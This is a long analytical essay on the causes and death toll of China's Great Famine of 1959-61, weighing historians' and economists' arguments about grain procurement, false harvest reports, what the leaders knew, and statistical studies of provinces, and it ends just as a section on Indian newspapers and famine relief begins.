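Many Chinese villagers were hungry before the communes existed. On 25 April 1958 the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports describing food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui 1.3 million people had no food. In Gansu, in the north-west, officials had counted 795 deaths among people with famine oedema since December. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein blames the previous winter's grain collection in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (2013), his review of a collection of archival documents. The party collected this grain during a campaign against "Rightists", people it accused of doubting socialism, and officials who collected too little risked being labelled Rightists.

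The Great Leap Forward then took labour away from farming. In August 1958 the party ordered villages to merge into people's communes, which took over the land, including family plots, and replaced family kitchens with communal canteens. Mao wanted to double steel output in a year, from 5.3 to 10.7 million tonnes, and villagers gave up pots, tools and hinges for the furnaces. Between 1957 and 1960 the farm workforce fell by about 33 million as people left for steelworks, dams, canals and cities. The anthropologist James C. Scott, writing in the London Review of Books in 2012, tells of a crippled veteran in Hunan who slipped a note to the visiting defence minister, Peng Dehuai. He wrote that the young and strong had gone to the steel mills and only women and children were left to bring in the harvest.

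Local officials competed to report enormous yields. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) attributes this to their wish to please Mao. He believed at least some of what they told him. On a tour of Hebei province that August, he asked what one county would do with all its extra food, and suggested that in future people could plant less and work half a day.

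Some bad news did reach Mao that autumn. In October he expressed concern that 40,000 people in the south-western province of Yunnan had starved. Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), describes how Mao condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that the officials did this because they feared being labelled Rightists. He told them to correct these abuses, but he would not give up the Leap.

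### Lushan and the harvest of 1959

By the time party leaders met at Lushan in July 1959, most of them wanted to extend the retreat from the Leap that had begun the previous winter. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, put their doubts to Mao in deferential terms. Ó Gráda points out in *Great Leap into Famine* (2011) that Peng's complaints were less about famine than about the follies of the campaign's first year. Mao took them as a challenge to his leadership, denounced Peng and his allies as an "anti-party clique" and dismissed Peng from his post. The journalist Yang Jisheng, whose history *Tombstone* came out in Hong Kong in 2008, found that several leaders who were on record as sharing Peng's misgivings then joined the attack on him, including the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, and the prime minister, Zhou Enlai.

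In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter thinks that if the leaders had changed course at Lushan, millions would have died rather than tens of millions. Bianco (2011), in *Frank Dikötter, Mao's Great Famine*, agrees that the meeting was decisive. The party began a new campaign against doubters, which reached down to the villages, instead of correcting the policy. It labelled about 3.65 million cadres as Rightists in 1959–60, and conceded in May 1961 that it had mislabelled 70 per cent of them.

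The state took more grain that winter than ever before, from a harvest about 15 per cent smaller than the last. Gross procurement is everything the state collected, and net procurement subtracts what it later sold back to villages short of grain. The rise Drèze and Sen report, from 17 to 28 per cent of output, is in net procurement, while the gross figure for 1959 was 39.7 per cent. The countryside kept 23 per cent less grain than the year before, and the cities received 14 per cent more.

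China was also selling grain abroad, partly to pay for industrial equipment. Its net cereal exports reached 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, more than twice the 1957 figure, and it still exported 2.7 million tonnes in 1960. Imports fell from 223,000 tonnes in 1958 to about 2,000 in 1959. The net exports of 1959 would have fed 21 million people for a year at a bare ration of 200 kilos each. But they were less than a tenth of the grain that left the villages for good, and most of the rest went to the cities.

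Bernstein estimates that China's leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes of grain that did not exist, equal to about half the real harvest of 1958. When communes failed to deliver the grain their officials had reported, Mao concluded that peasants were under-reporting their crops and hiding the surplus. The party sent cadres to find it. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, leaders had their subordinates beaten and tortured, and the subordinates went home and did the same to villagers. One commune's party secretary announced that any cadre who refused to take part in the beatings was a Rightist.

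Some peasants did hide grain because they expected the state to take it. Beijing had no independent reporters or inspectors, so it had no good way to tell whether villagers who said they had no grain left were telling the truth. After Lushan, it was much safer for officials to assume that they were lying.

### Xinyang and the turn of 1960–61

The worst months nationally were January to April 1960, after the grain had run out and before the new crops were ready. In Xinyang, a prefecture in the central province of Henan, hunger and violence killed 1.05 million people, or 14 per cent of the population, mostly between October 1959 and April 1960. Local party leaders had the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters appealing for help. Across the country, militiamen on the roads turned back people who tried to flee. More of the victims seem to have died of starvation than of disease, which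 is unusual for a famine. Ó Gráda suggests that the controls on movement may have contributed to this by limiting the spread of infection, as may the vaccination campaigns of the early 1950s.

Officials also stopped the mail outside Xinyang. The documents that Bernstein reviews include six cases in which officials intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders. A county party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. In one of them, a propaganda department official had told Mao about false harvest figures and mass starvation. His superiors subjected him to public humiliation and hard labour. In Shizhu, some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints. Investigators who later compared such letters with events there found them "fairly accurate".

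A frank report on Xinyang reached Mao in October 1960, about six months after deaths there peaked. He was shocked and blamed class enemies and abusive local officials, but he also ordered investigations. Within a month, teams were on their way to the provinces. The party made concessions to the peasants and moved workers back from industry to farming. Early in 1961 it began buying grain from the West, and imports for the year came to 5.8 million tonnes. The communal canteens closed soon afterwards.

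In the spring of 1961 Liu Shaoqi went to his home district in Hunan and questioned villagers directly instead of relying on local officials. The government had blamed the weather, but the villagers told him there had been no drought the year before. Liu came to accept a local saying that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. The evidence on weather is still mixed. An index built by the economist Y. Y. Kueh attributes 72 per cent of the shortfall in yields in 1960 to weather and more than all of it in 1961, but Kueh also thought that farming would have slumped even without a natural disaster. Rainfall records suggest that the drought of 1960 was milder than those of 1972 and 1997, neither of which led to famine.

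### Did the leaders know?

In *Key Arguments*, a summary on his website, Dikötter says it is "largely a myth" that the state took too much grain because it overestimated the harvest. He allows that this may be partly true of autumn 1958, but thinks that from then on the party usually knew it was starving people. He also identifies a motive. China had ordered a great deal of foreign equipment in 1958, and Zhou Enlai pressed the countryside for grain to pay for it. In his article *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter says that Mao received many reports about the countryside and still demanded more food. The historian Zhou Xun (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, likewise concludes that the Leap's failure was soon obvious and that the authorities deliberately ignored it.

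Much of this argument depends on a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959. According to the minutes, Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain. He also said, "It is better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. Dikötter reads this as evidence that Mao accepted mass death. Bernstein thinks it was hyperbole, like Mao's remarks about nuclear war, and points out that soon afterwards Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation.

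Garnaut went further in a 2013 article on Dikötter's use of documents, arguing that the "people" in the sentence were a metaphor for industrial projects. At the same meeting, Mao had called for cutting 1,078 major projects to 500 so that the remaining ones would have enough materials, and Dikötter leaves this out. Dikötter replied that "people" would be a strange metaphor to use in the middle of a famine. Garnaut also accused Dikötter of taking findings from Yang Jisheng's work and stripping them of the context Yang had supplied.

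Mao's remarks about the projects make it unsafe to read his sentence about half the people dying as an order to starve people. His remark about taking a third of the grain is better evidence against him, because nobody disputes that he was talking about grain, but he did not say whether he meant gross or net procurement. The state then collected well over a third by the gross measure and less than a third by the net one. Word of the sentence about half the people dying may have spread, because a poster soon appeared in Shandong claiming that Chairman Mao had given orders to let half the population starve.

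Ó Gráda uses much of Dikötter's own narrative to argue that China's leaders were ignorant of how bad the famine was. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao really knew what was happening. The news from Xinyang visibly shook Mao, and Liu had to visit his home village to discover how bad things were. Unlike the Soviet Union, China had no secret police capable of checking what provincial leaders reported. Ó Gráda's verdict is "culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions.

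Yang's view is similar, though he judges the system more harshly. His father starved to death in April 1959, and Yang intended *Tombstone* as a memorial to him, to the other victims and to the system that killed them. Yang portrays Mao as sometimes credulous and sometimes suspicious. Mao urged officials to speak frankly, sometimes praised those who did, and complained that people would not tell him the truth, even though he had purged Peng Dehuai for doing so.

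The archives alone aren't enough to settle the question. Zhou Xun chose 121 documents for her collection from about a thousand, and 56 of the 121 concern Sichuan province. About two-thirds of the collection dates from 1961 and 1962, after Mao had ordered inquiries into the conduct of officials from the county level down. The documents contain much evidence of what local cadres did, but little about provincial leaders and even less about which reports reached Mao in the winter of 1959.

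The dates of the surviving evidence suggest that what the leaders knew changed over time. Until the summer of 1959 they had repeated, fairly specific warnings of hunger: the telephone reports of April 1958, the deaths in Yunnan and the 25.2 million at risk. They responded with partial corrections. At Lushan they punished Peng Dehuai, who had asked for further corrections, and after that reports of rural deaths seem largely to have stopped reaching the top. Mao and his colleagues may well not have known in early 1960 how many people were dying, but when they renewed the policy they knew it had already starved people, and they had just seen its critics punished.

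News about the cities still reached the leaders. In July 1960 the Food Ministry reported that Beijing and Tianjin had four days of grain left and Shanghai two. In August 1961, when no top leader could claim not to know about the famine, Zhou Enlai told the Central Committee that "we must tighten the countryside to protect the cities." Unrest in Shanghai could threaten the government in a way that hunger in a remote county could not. Better information would have changed little here, because the leaders understood the choice they were making. Zhou did send relief grain to three of the worst-hit provinces in late 1960, and he later helped to move 20 million recent migrants out of the cities, which reduced the grain the state had to take from the villages.

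Mao gave his own explanation of the disaster to a conference of some 7,000 officials in January 1962. Without democracy, he said, leaders would have "no understanding of what is happening down below" and would decide on the basis of one-sided and incorrect material. Drèze and Sen quote this as an admission that central planning fails when people at the bottom cannot speak. It supports the argument that democracy helps prevent famine by keeping leaders informed, and it comes from the person best placed to know. It was also convenient for Mao, because it blamed poor reports when Liu was blaming the centre. Mao said the purpose of democracy was "true centralism", and he did not mention what had happened to Peng for speaking up at Lushan.

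### How demographers estimate the deaths

The simplest estimate uses the official death rates without correction. The rate was 10.8 per thousand in 1957, then 12.0, 14.6, 25.4 and 14.2 from 1958 to 1961. The increases over the 1957 rate add up to 23 per thousand, or about 15 million excess deaths in a population of 650 million. Ó Gráda reaches the same total by fitting a curve to the falling death rate and counting only the excess deaths from 1959 to 1961.

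The official death rates are too low because many deaths went unregistered. Demographers correct them with the censuses of 1953 and 1964, taken before and after the famine. If few people enter or leave a country, its population grows between two censuses by the number of births minus the number of deaths. Suppose the population grows from 600 million to 700 million, while the registers show 200 million births and 100 million deaths. These figures are consistent, but they would also be consistent if the registers had missed 50 million births and 50 million deaths. A survey can show whether that happened. In 1982 interviewers asked a large national sample of Chinese women about the children they had borne. If such a survey implies 250 million births, there must have been 150 million deaths.

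Using this kind of evidence, the American demographer Ansley Coale calculated that China's registers had missed about a fifth of births and more than a third of deaths between the two censuses. If they missed a third of deaths every year, the true rise in deaths during the famine was one and a half times the official one, which gives between 22 and 23 million excess deaths rather than 15 million. The total is higher if officials missed a larger share of deaths during the famine than in ordinary years, which is plausible but hard to measure. Coale put the death rate for 1960 at nearly 39 per thousand, which implies that registration missed about 35 per cent of that year's deaths. Judith Banister, another American demographer, put the rate at 44.6 per thousand, which implies that registration missed 43 per cent.

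| Estimate | Excess deaths | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coale, 1981 | 16.5 million | The first official figures released |
| Peng Xizhe, 1987 | 23 million | Population data from the provinces |
| Coale, 1984 | about 27 million | Censuses, fertility survey and corrected registration |
| Basil Ashton and colleagues, 1984 | 29.5 million | Similar data, with a full allowance for unreported deaths |
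| Cao Shuji, 2005 | 32.5 million | Local histories, known as gazetteers |
| Yang Jisheng, 2008 | 36 million | His judgement from archives and other scholars' estimates |
| Dikötter, 2010 | at least 45 million | Cao's figure, raised to match local archives |

Banister's total, which Garnaut gives as about 27 million and others as 30 million, is also near the middle of this list. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites the whole range, from 16.5 to 45 million.

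None of the corrected figures is precise. Banister called her adjustment for missing deaths an "arbitrary estimation process". The economist Carl Riskin argued that the baseline Ashton and colleagues assumed for child deaths made their estimate of excess deaths among children too high. In his 2007 study, Ó Gráda considered 25 million deaths as plausible as 15 million.

### The highest estimate

Dikötter's total depends on two steps that other scholars have criticised. He began with Cao's 32.5 million, which came from local gazetteers. Where he could compare the gazetteers with archival reports, the reports often recorded more deaths, so he raised the national figure by well over a third. This assumes that the places he could check were typical of the rest. His archives did not include those of Anhui and Henan, two of the worst-hit provinces.

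The second step was to take 10 deaths per thousand as the normal rate. Ó Gráda thinks this is implausibly low. The rate just after the revolution was probably about 25, and if the Communists had cut it to 10 in under a decade, they would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine began. With 650 million people and a four-year famine, each extra death per thousand in the normal rate lowers the estimate of excess deaths by 2.6 million, so a baseline of 15 would lower it by 13 million. The sociologist Andrew Walder adds that Dikötter's total doesn't fit the number of survivors at each age in the censuses.

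In a talk published by the Cato Institute, Yang called his figure of 36 million deaths "my own judgment" and accepted that others might doubt it.

### The lowest estimates

The Indian economist Patnaik (2004), in *The Republic of Hunger*, argues that the figure of 30 million deaths has no scholarly basis. She says some versions of it compare the actual population with the population expected without the famine, and so count as dead about 19 million people who were never born. That would be a serious mistake, as she says, but she acknowledges that Coale and Banister used a different method. She objects instead that they rejected the official birth rate, which came from a 1953 sample of 30 million people, and relied on a survey taken almost thirty years later. They then had to decide how to spread the extra deaths over the years. They also measured excess deaths against a straight-line decline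 in the death rate, which would eventually reach zero if it continued.

Patnaik's point about spreading the deaths is a good one, and it is the main reason to treat 27 or 30 million as approximate. The straight line is less of a problem because it is only used to estimate what would have happened over a few years. Patnaik also observes that China's official death rate in the worst year, 25.4 per thousand, was hardly above India's ordinary rate of 24.6. This is a fair reminder of how many Indians died in normal years, but it doesn't measure how far China's own rate rose. Even the official figures give about 15 million excess deaths when measured against 1957.

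In articles published in 2013, Sun Jingxian, a Chinese mathematics professor, put deaths from malnutrition below 2.5 million and called the figure of 30 million a "massive rumour". He argues that the missing people were migrants. Tens of millions of villagers moved to the cities during the Leap, and the government later sent many of them back. He says they dropped out of the household registers in the process and reappeared over the following years.

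Garnaut replies that Sun is explaining a gap between two of the least reliable sets of figures. Planners had assumed that the population would grow by 2 to 3 per cent a year, and officials commonly adjusted the annual totals to match. Sun does not deal with the censuses, the fertility surveys or the death rates. Migration can remove living people from a register, but it cannot explain why officials recorded more than twice as many deaths per thousand in 1960 as in 1957. Yang Songlin, an ally of Sun, noticed that there were fewer people over 65 in the 1964 census than in the 1953 census, and far fewer in the provinces where the famine was worst.

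*China's Shiny New History* (Asia Sentinel, 2011) reports that an official history of the party gives 10 million deaths. That is four times Sun's figure, but party journals still published his work. His 2013 articles appeared soon after the leadership began a campaign against "historical nihilism", its term for histories that dwell on the party's failures. Yang Jisheng published a long rebuttal in a liberal history magazine. At a conference in Wuhan in 2014, with Sun present, Yang complained that most of the audience knew Sun's argument from the internet, but few had read *Tombstone*, which the government did not allow mainland bookshops to sell.

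## Statistical studies of China's provinces and counties in the famine years

In 1960 the official death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui but 18.4 in neighbouring Jiangsu, according to figures reproduced in Lin and Yang's *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* (1998). The two provinces had the same national leaders, censorship and commune system. Economists have used differences like this to study what caused the famine. They have also used them to study whether the state would have taken less grain if local officials had reported their harvests truthfully, which the archives leave open.

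### How much food the countryside kept

Meng and colleagues first ask whether villages had enough food left after the state took its share. The 19 provinces with complete data grew 123 million tonnes of grain in 1959, and net procurement took 24 per cent of it. That left about 237 kilos for each rural inhabitant, or 2,329 calories a day if shared equally. The researchers estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth, but only 804 to stay alive. Both averages include children and old people, who need less than working adults. On these figures, the countryside kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death. Meng and colleagues conclude that a general shortage cannot explain the famine, and that some villages must have kept far less than others.

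There is little evidence for the figure of 804 calories. The calculation starts from 900 calories a day for a working-age man, which is 43 per cent of his estimated needs for heavy labour, and assumes that everyone else can also survive on 43 per cent of their normal needs. The 900 comes partly from the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, in which, according to the paper, volunteers ate as little as 900 calories a day without dying. But the 36 men in that experiment ate just under 1,600 calories a day on average. After 24 weeks, under medical supervision, they had lost about a quarter of their body weight.

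*The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2017) uses county records, some of them secret until recently, to estimate how deaths rose as food ran short. It estimates that the death rate climbed steeply once people had less than about 1,800 calories a day, a much higher threshold than the one Meng and colleagues use. If that is the danger level, the rural average in 1959 was only about 30 per cent above it, and the state could have brought the average down to it by taking 41 per cent of the harvest, compared with 73 per cent for Meng and colleagues' threshold. Gross procurement across China was 39.7 per cent that year, and villages also had to save seed from the grain they kept.

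The true threshold may be below 1,800 calories a day, since people in the worst parts of Bihar lived on about 1,200 in 1967 and far fewer died than in China. Unequal distribution is still part of the explanation, but it need not have been extreme. On Kasahara and Li's estimate, a village that kept a quarter less grain than average was already in danger.

### Higher mortality on better land

Meng and colleagues also found that death rates were higher where the land was more productive. To show this, they needed a measure of the harvest that officials could not have falsified. They used data from the years before and after the Leap to estimate how a province's grain output depended on its temperature, rainfall, soil and climate, land area and rural population, which together accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in output. They then used the same formula to estimate harvests for the Leap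 years.

In ordinary years, provinces with more grain per head had about the same death rates as the others. After the harvests of 1958 to 1960, a province with 10 per cent more grain per head had a death rate about 1.4 per cent higher. The relationship was strongest after the 1959 harvest and had disappeared after the 1960 harvest, by which time the government had begun to respond.

Officials might have falsified death figures too, so Meng and colleagues looked for the famine's effects in the 1990 census. Famine kills infants and prevents births, so a badly hit county should have unusually few people born in those years. In 511 counties, they compared the number of people born in each year with the local soil and spring weather. Better conditions for growing grain were associated with fewer people born around the famine, but not with fewer born later. The pattern also held among counties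 in the same province. This check is important because Kasahara and Li find that most of the variation in how far county death rates rose was within provinces, and provincial averages hide it. But the method cannot count deaths among the old, or separate infants who died from children who were never born.

The imputed harvest is an estimate of what the land and weather should have produced, and peasants may have brought in much less. If the more productive provinces had pursued the Leap more zealously, they might have lost more of their crops to bad policy, and the imputed figures would not show those losses. Meng and colleagues tested this in 17 provinces using five signs of zeal, including steel production, attendance at communal canteens and the purges of 1957. The more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. This makes the problem less likely, but five rough indicators in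 17 provinces cannot rule it out.

The sample also leaves out Sichuan, China's most populous province. Sichuan's official death rate was 47 per thousand in 1959 and 54 in 1960, compared with 11.3 before the famine. In a population of about 70 million, that implies about 5.5 million excess deaths in two years, more than a third of the 15 million that the official rates imply for the whole country. Meng and colleagues state that their 19 provinces suffered about 87 per cent of all famine deaths, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Including Sichuan might have strengthened their result, because Fan and colleagues list it among the provinces with relatively high grain output per head.

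### How a fixed quota can starve the richer region

Meng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the state set grain quotas. Suppose that two regions of equal size each need 100 units of grain to feed themselves. Planners expect the more fertile region to harvest 200 units and the less fertile one 120, so they set quotas of 100 and 20 in advance. Both harvests then fall 15 per cent short. The more fertile region harvests 170 units, hands over 100 and keeps 70. The less fertile region harvests 102, hands over 20 and keeps 82. People go hungry in both regions, but the hunger is worse in the more fertile one.

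Together the two regions grew 272 units, more than the 200 they needed. If the planners had waited for the harvest and taken only each region's surplus, they would have collected 70 units from one and 2 from the other, and everyone in the countryside would have had enough to eat. But the cities would have received 72 units instead of 120.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a region needs N, planners expect a harvest of E and the actual harvest is H, the quota is E − N. The region keeps H − (E − N), which equals N − (E − H). It therefore falls short of its needs by E − H, the amount by which planners overestimated its harvest. If every region's harvest is below expectations by the same percentage, this shortfall is largest where the expected harvest was largest.

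China's system resembled this example. The government set quotas at the start of the year, collected the grain in October and November, and measured the harvest only afterwards. Verifying the figures often took more than a year, so planners usually worked from harvest data at least two years old. The purges of 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians who might have made better projections.

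Quotas were fixed so that a village could not keep more grain by reporting a smaller harvest. But this also meant that a truthful report of a bad harvest did not help the village that year. In an earlier version of the study, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) relate this to the argument by the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek that central planners could never gather the information they needed in time.

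To estimate how many deaths this caused, Meng and colleagues worked out what planners would have expected each province to harvest by projecting the harvest of two years earlier forward at the province's recent rate of growth. They then compared death rates with the gap between the expected and imputed harvests, and calculated how many people would have died without that gap. By this method, inflexible procurement accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths in the 19 provinces, depending on what else they control for.

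The estimated death rates behind these percentages do not rise steadily with the gap. Before adjustment for the size of the urban population, the death rate was 13.6 per thousand where there was almost no gap, 12.6 where the gap was 10 to 30 kilos per person, 16.3 where it was 30 to 50 kilos, and about 14.3 where it was larger. The 16.3 figure is uncertain by several deaths per thousand. Meng and colleagues call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and it is stronger evidence that outdated quotas killed many people than it is for any particular estimate of their share of the deaths.

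### Outdated figures or false ones?

Fan and colleagues doubt that quotas were rigid by design. They compared procurement with changes in output for each year from 1954 to 1962, and found that provinces with worse harvests generally delivered less, except in 1959 and 1960. After the floods of 1954, for example, the state cut Hubei's deliveries from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent 0.45 million tonnes into the province, which normally supplied other parts of China. Fan and colleagues infer that the system could adjust when leaders in Beijing knew about a bad harvest, and that in 1959 and 1960 they didn't.

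Kasahara and Li's county data support the first part of this. During the Leap, a county's procurement rate depended on its harvest two years earlier, not its current one, while in other years the current harvest counted for more. They calculate that 28 per cent fewer excess deaths would have occurred in 1960 if the state had still been following its 1957 procurement rules. Meng and colleagues treat inflexibility as a general weakness of central planning that the politics of the Leap made worse. If the quotas adjusted reasonably well before 1958, the politics deserve more of the blame. But a flood was also unusually safe for an official to report, whereas admitting to a bad harvest in 1959 could look like doubt about the Leap, even if the system could still respond.

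Fan and colleagues estimate that officials in Shandong reported a 1958 harvest about four times its real size, and that even Jilin, the most honest of 22 provinces, added 13 per cent. National leaders knew that the figures were inflated but did not discount them enough. In November 1958 the vice-premier Tan Zhenlin told Mao that, after allowing for exaggeration, the harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and at worst 375 million, when it was really about 200 million. The head of the national statistics bureau, Xue Muqiao, had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them.

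Beginning in 1958, the central government set grain yield targets for most counties based on their location. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, consider all of these targets unrealistically high.

Fan and colleagues also used each level of government's grain decisions to infer whether it knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere, and provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to resell to hungry villages. In data for 1954 to 1966, resales were already higher in the worst-hit provinces by 1959, but those provinces did not send out less grain than others until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine in 1959 and that Beijing did not.

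The evidence about the provinces is stronger than the evidence about Beijing. The test assumes that national leaders would have cut the transfers if they had known. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao could not have accepted mass death among peasants, who were the party's main base of support. But Zhou Enlai still put the cities first in August 1961, when he certainly knew about the famine. Fan and colleagues also mention that a few reports of grain shortages reached Beijing in 1959, and that leaders there told the provinces to solve the problem themselves. If they are right about the provinces, news of the famine had reached provincial governments by 1959 but was mostly not reaching Beijing.

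### Cities, exports and the failed harvest

Lin and Yang's own explanation starts with how food was divided between town and country. City residents had a legal right to a grain ration, while villagers were entitled only to what remained after procurement. Their paper *Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959-61* (2000) tests how much this mattered, using data on 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. In ordinary years, neither the rural share of a province's population nor its grain output per head explained differences in death rates, but during the famine both did. A 10 per cent larger rural share was associated with a 6.4 per cent higher death rate, and a 10 per cent fall in grain output per head with a 4.7 per cent higher death rate.

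Lin and Yang take this as support for Sen's view that people's entitlement to food matters as well as the amount available. The two percentages do not show which cause killed more people, because the harvest and the rural share did not vary by the same amount. Rural provinces may also have coped worse for other reasons, such as poor transport.

Lin and Yang's finding that smaller harvests raised mortality is compatible with Meng and colleagues' finding that mortality was higher in productive provinces. Lin and Yang allow for each province's usual conditions, so they measure what happened when its output fell, while Meng and colleagues compare provinces with one another. In the two-region example, the richer region has both the larger harvest and the larger loss.

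The harvest fell largely because of government policy. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), attribute 61 per cent of the decline in output to excessive grain procurement and the diversion of resources from farming to industry. Procurement left peasants too hungry to work properly, so one year's famine helped to cause the next year's poor harvest. False reports also led Mao to believe that China had solved its grain problem. He proposed sowing grain on only a third of the farmland, and the area under grain fell by nearly 10 per cent in 1959.

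Justin Lin puts more weight on the loss of peasants' right to leave their collectives. In a voluntary collective, hard workers could threaten to leave if others idled, which kept everyone working. That threat disappeared once membership was compulsory. In support, Lin and Yang point out that farm productivity stayed low until 1978, long after the government had abandoned the most extreme policies of the Leap.

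Kasahara and Li estimate that the rise in grain exports between 1957 and 1959 accounts for 10 to 12 per cent of excess deaths in 1960. China exported more of some crops than others, so they compared counties that specialised in the exported crops with counties that grew other crops. The estimate comes from their first draft, which they revised and published as *Grain exports and the causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2020).

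### Careers and zeal

Some provincial leaders may have taken more grain because they had more to gain from pleasing Mao. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were non-voting alternates. Alternates could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater status and privileges, while full members had little chance of reaching the next level, the Politburo. Kung and Chen reported that provinces run by alternates had about 3 per cent higher excess procurement and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people, and that political rank explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

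These figures are now too doubtful to rely on. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern about it. They warned that Kung and Chen might have misreported some of their statistical models and compiled some indicators incorrectly, in ways that "make the core findings unreliable". Kung and Chen had told the editors that the original data were unavailable. The problem may also affect the work of Meng and colleagues, who took one of their five measures of zeal from Kung and Chen's data.

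Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had meanwhile tested the idea differently, by comparing leaders who ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership. The gap in procurement between them was three times as large as the average gap between full and alternate members. This gives the theory some support, but it is not independent confirmation, because Kung also co-wrote the original article.

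Zeal is difficult to measure. The political scientist Dali Yang used participation in communal canteens, which ranged from about 17 to 98 per cent across the provinces. He argued that participation was higher where fewer people belonged to the party, because outsiders were trying to prove their loyalty. Lin and Yang object that party members made up only 0.7 to 3.1 per cent of each province's population, and that such small differences could hardly explain the wide range in canteen participation. They think provincial leaders' attitudes mattered more.

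In their examples, Sichuan and Hunan kept sending out large amounts of grain while their own people starved. Guangdong and Jilin managed to reduce their deliveries, and deaths there rose much less. Jilin had also exaggerated its harvest the least, but Guangdong was among the worst exaggerators. This suggests that a leader's willingness to withhold grain may sometimes have mattered more than his honesty about the harvest.

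### Why the shares cannot be added

| Study | Cause | Share attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Inflexible procurement | 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths in 19 provinces |
| Kasahara and Li | Higher procurement rates than in 1957 | 57 per cent of excess deaths in 1960 |
| Kasahara and Li | Fall in farm output | 44 per cent of excess deaths in 1960 |
| Kasahara and Li | More rigid procurement rules than in 1957 | 28 per cent of excess deaths in 1960 |
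| Kasahara and Li | Increase in grain exports | 10 per cent of excess deaths in 1960 |
| Li and Yang | Diversion of resources and excessive procurement | 61 per cent of the fall in output |
| Kung and Chen | Leaders' political rank | 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate, now unreliable |

Kasahara and Li's four shares add up to 139 per cent, even though they all come from one model. The two-region example shows how this can happen. The richer region ended up 30 units short of the food it needed, but would have had enough with either a normal harvest or a quota that adjusted to the harvest. The bad harvest and the fixed quota therefore each account for the whole shortfall, and their shares add up to 200 per cent. In the same way, many of the people who died in 1960 would have lived if the state had corrected any one of several mistakes, so their deaths appear in the total of each study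 that examines one of those mistakes.

False reports and ambitious leaders also did more harm when the harvest was bad. Suppose officials in the richer region had exaggerated, so that planners expected 220 units and set a quota of 120. The region would have kept 80 units in a normal year, but only 50 after the bad harvest. If its leader had instead delivered 10 units more than the original quota of 100 to win promotion, the region would have kept 60 after the bad harvest. Because death rates rise steeply once food falls below a certain level, losing the same 10 units causes more deaths in a region that is already hungry. The number of deaths a study attributes to false reports or to ambition therefore depends on its assumptions about the harvest and the quotas.

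Sen's two channels would not have helped equally with every cause of death. Some people died because of false reports. Journalists and market prices could have shown that these were false, but Beijing controlled the press and had closed the private grain markets. Others died because the plans were too inflexible to change even when reports were true. News from the villages in the winter of 1959–60 would have reached Beijing long before the planners' own verified figures, but it would have saved lives only if the government had been ready to send grain back. India's relief works both showed where people were in need and provided them with relief.

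Better information would have done less to change the behaviour of leaders who put their careers or the cities first. Elections might have changed it, because about 80 per cent of Chinese people worked in agriculture and could have voted out a government that took their food. But no province had a free press or contested elections, so comparing provinces cannot show how many lives either would have saved.

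## Statistical comparisons across Indian states and across countries

No Chinese province had a free press in 1959, but the readership of India's free press varied greatly from state to state. Between 1958 and 1992, newspapers in Kerala, in the far south, distributed about 151 copies a day per thousand people, compared with 16 in Orissa, in the east. Economists have used such differences to test whether governments provide more relief where more people read newspapers. Other researchers have compared countries that hold elections with countries that don't.

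### Why a politician would provide relief

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) starts from a model of one politician facing one election. Some politicians would always help disaster victims, and some never would. The model is about the rest, who help if it improves their chances of re-election. Voters don't know which type is in office, but they may learn that the government has provided relief, either by receiving it or by reading about it. Those who learn this can rule out the type that never helps, so they vote to re-elect the politician.

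Less than half the population is vulnerable to droughts and floods, and only some of these people are victims in any one year. The other vulnerable people still have a reason to care, because they may need help next time. This partly explains why people who are not starving would punish a government for a famine.

Let γ be the vulnerable share of the population, σ their turnout, and s the share of them who have learned about the relief. Everyone else votes for unrelated reasons, and a share v of them, which nobody can predict exactly, supports the politician. The politician wins if

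γσs + (1 − γ)v > ½.

Suppose 40 per cent of people are vulnerable and half of them vote. If a quarter of those voters hear about the relief, it is worth 5 percentage points to the politician who provides it (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). If newspapers raise that share to three-quarters, the relief is worth 15 points. Higher turnout also makes relief more valuable to the politician. A closer race does too, because a few points are more likely to decide the result, whereas a politician who is certain to win or lose provides no relief.

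The politician in this model already knows about the disaster, and newspapers matter because they tell voters how the government responded. The model therefore includes Sen's incentive channel but not his information channel. In real data, either channel could produce a link between newspapers and relief.

### Newspapers and relief in sixteen Indian states

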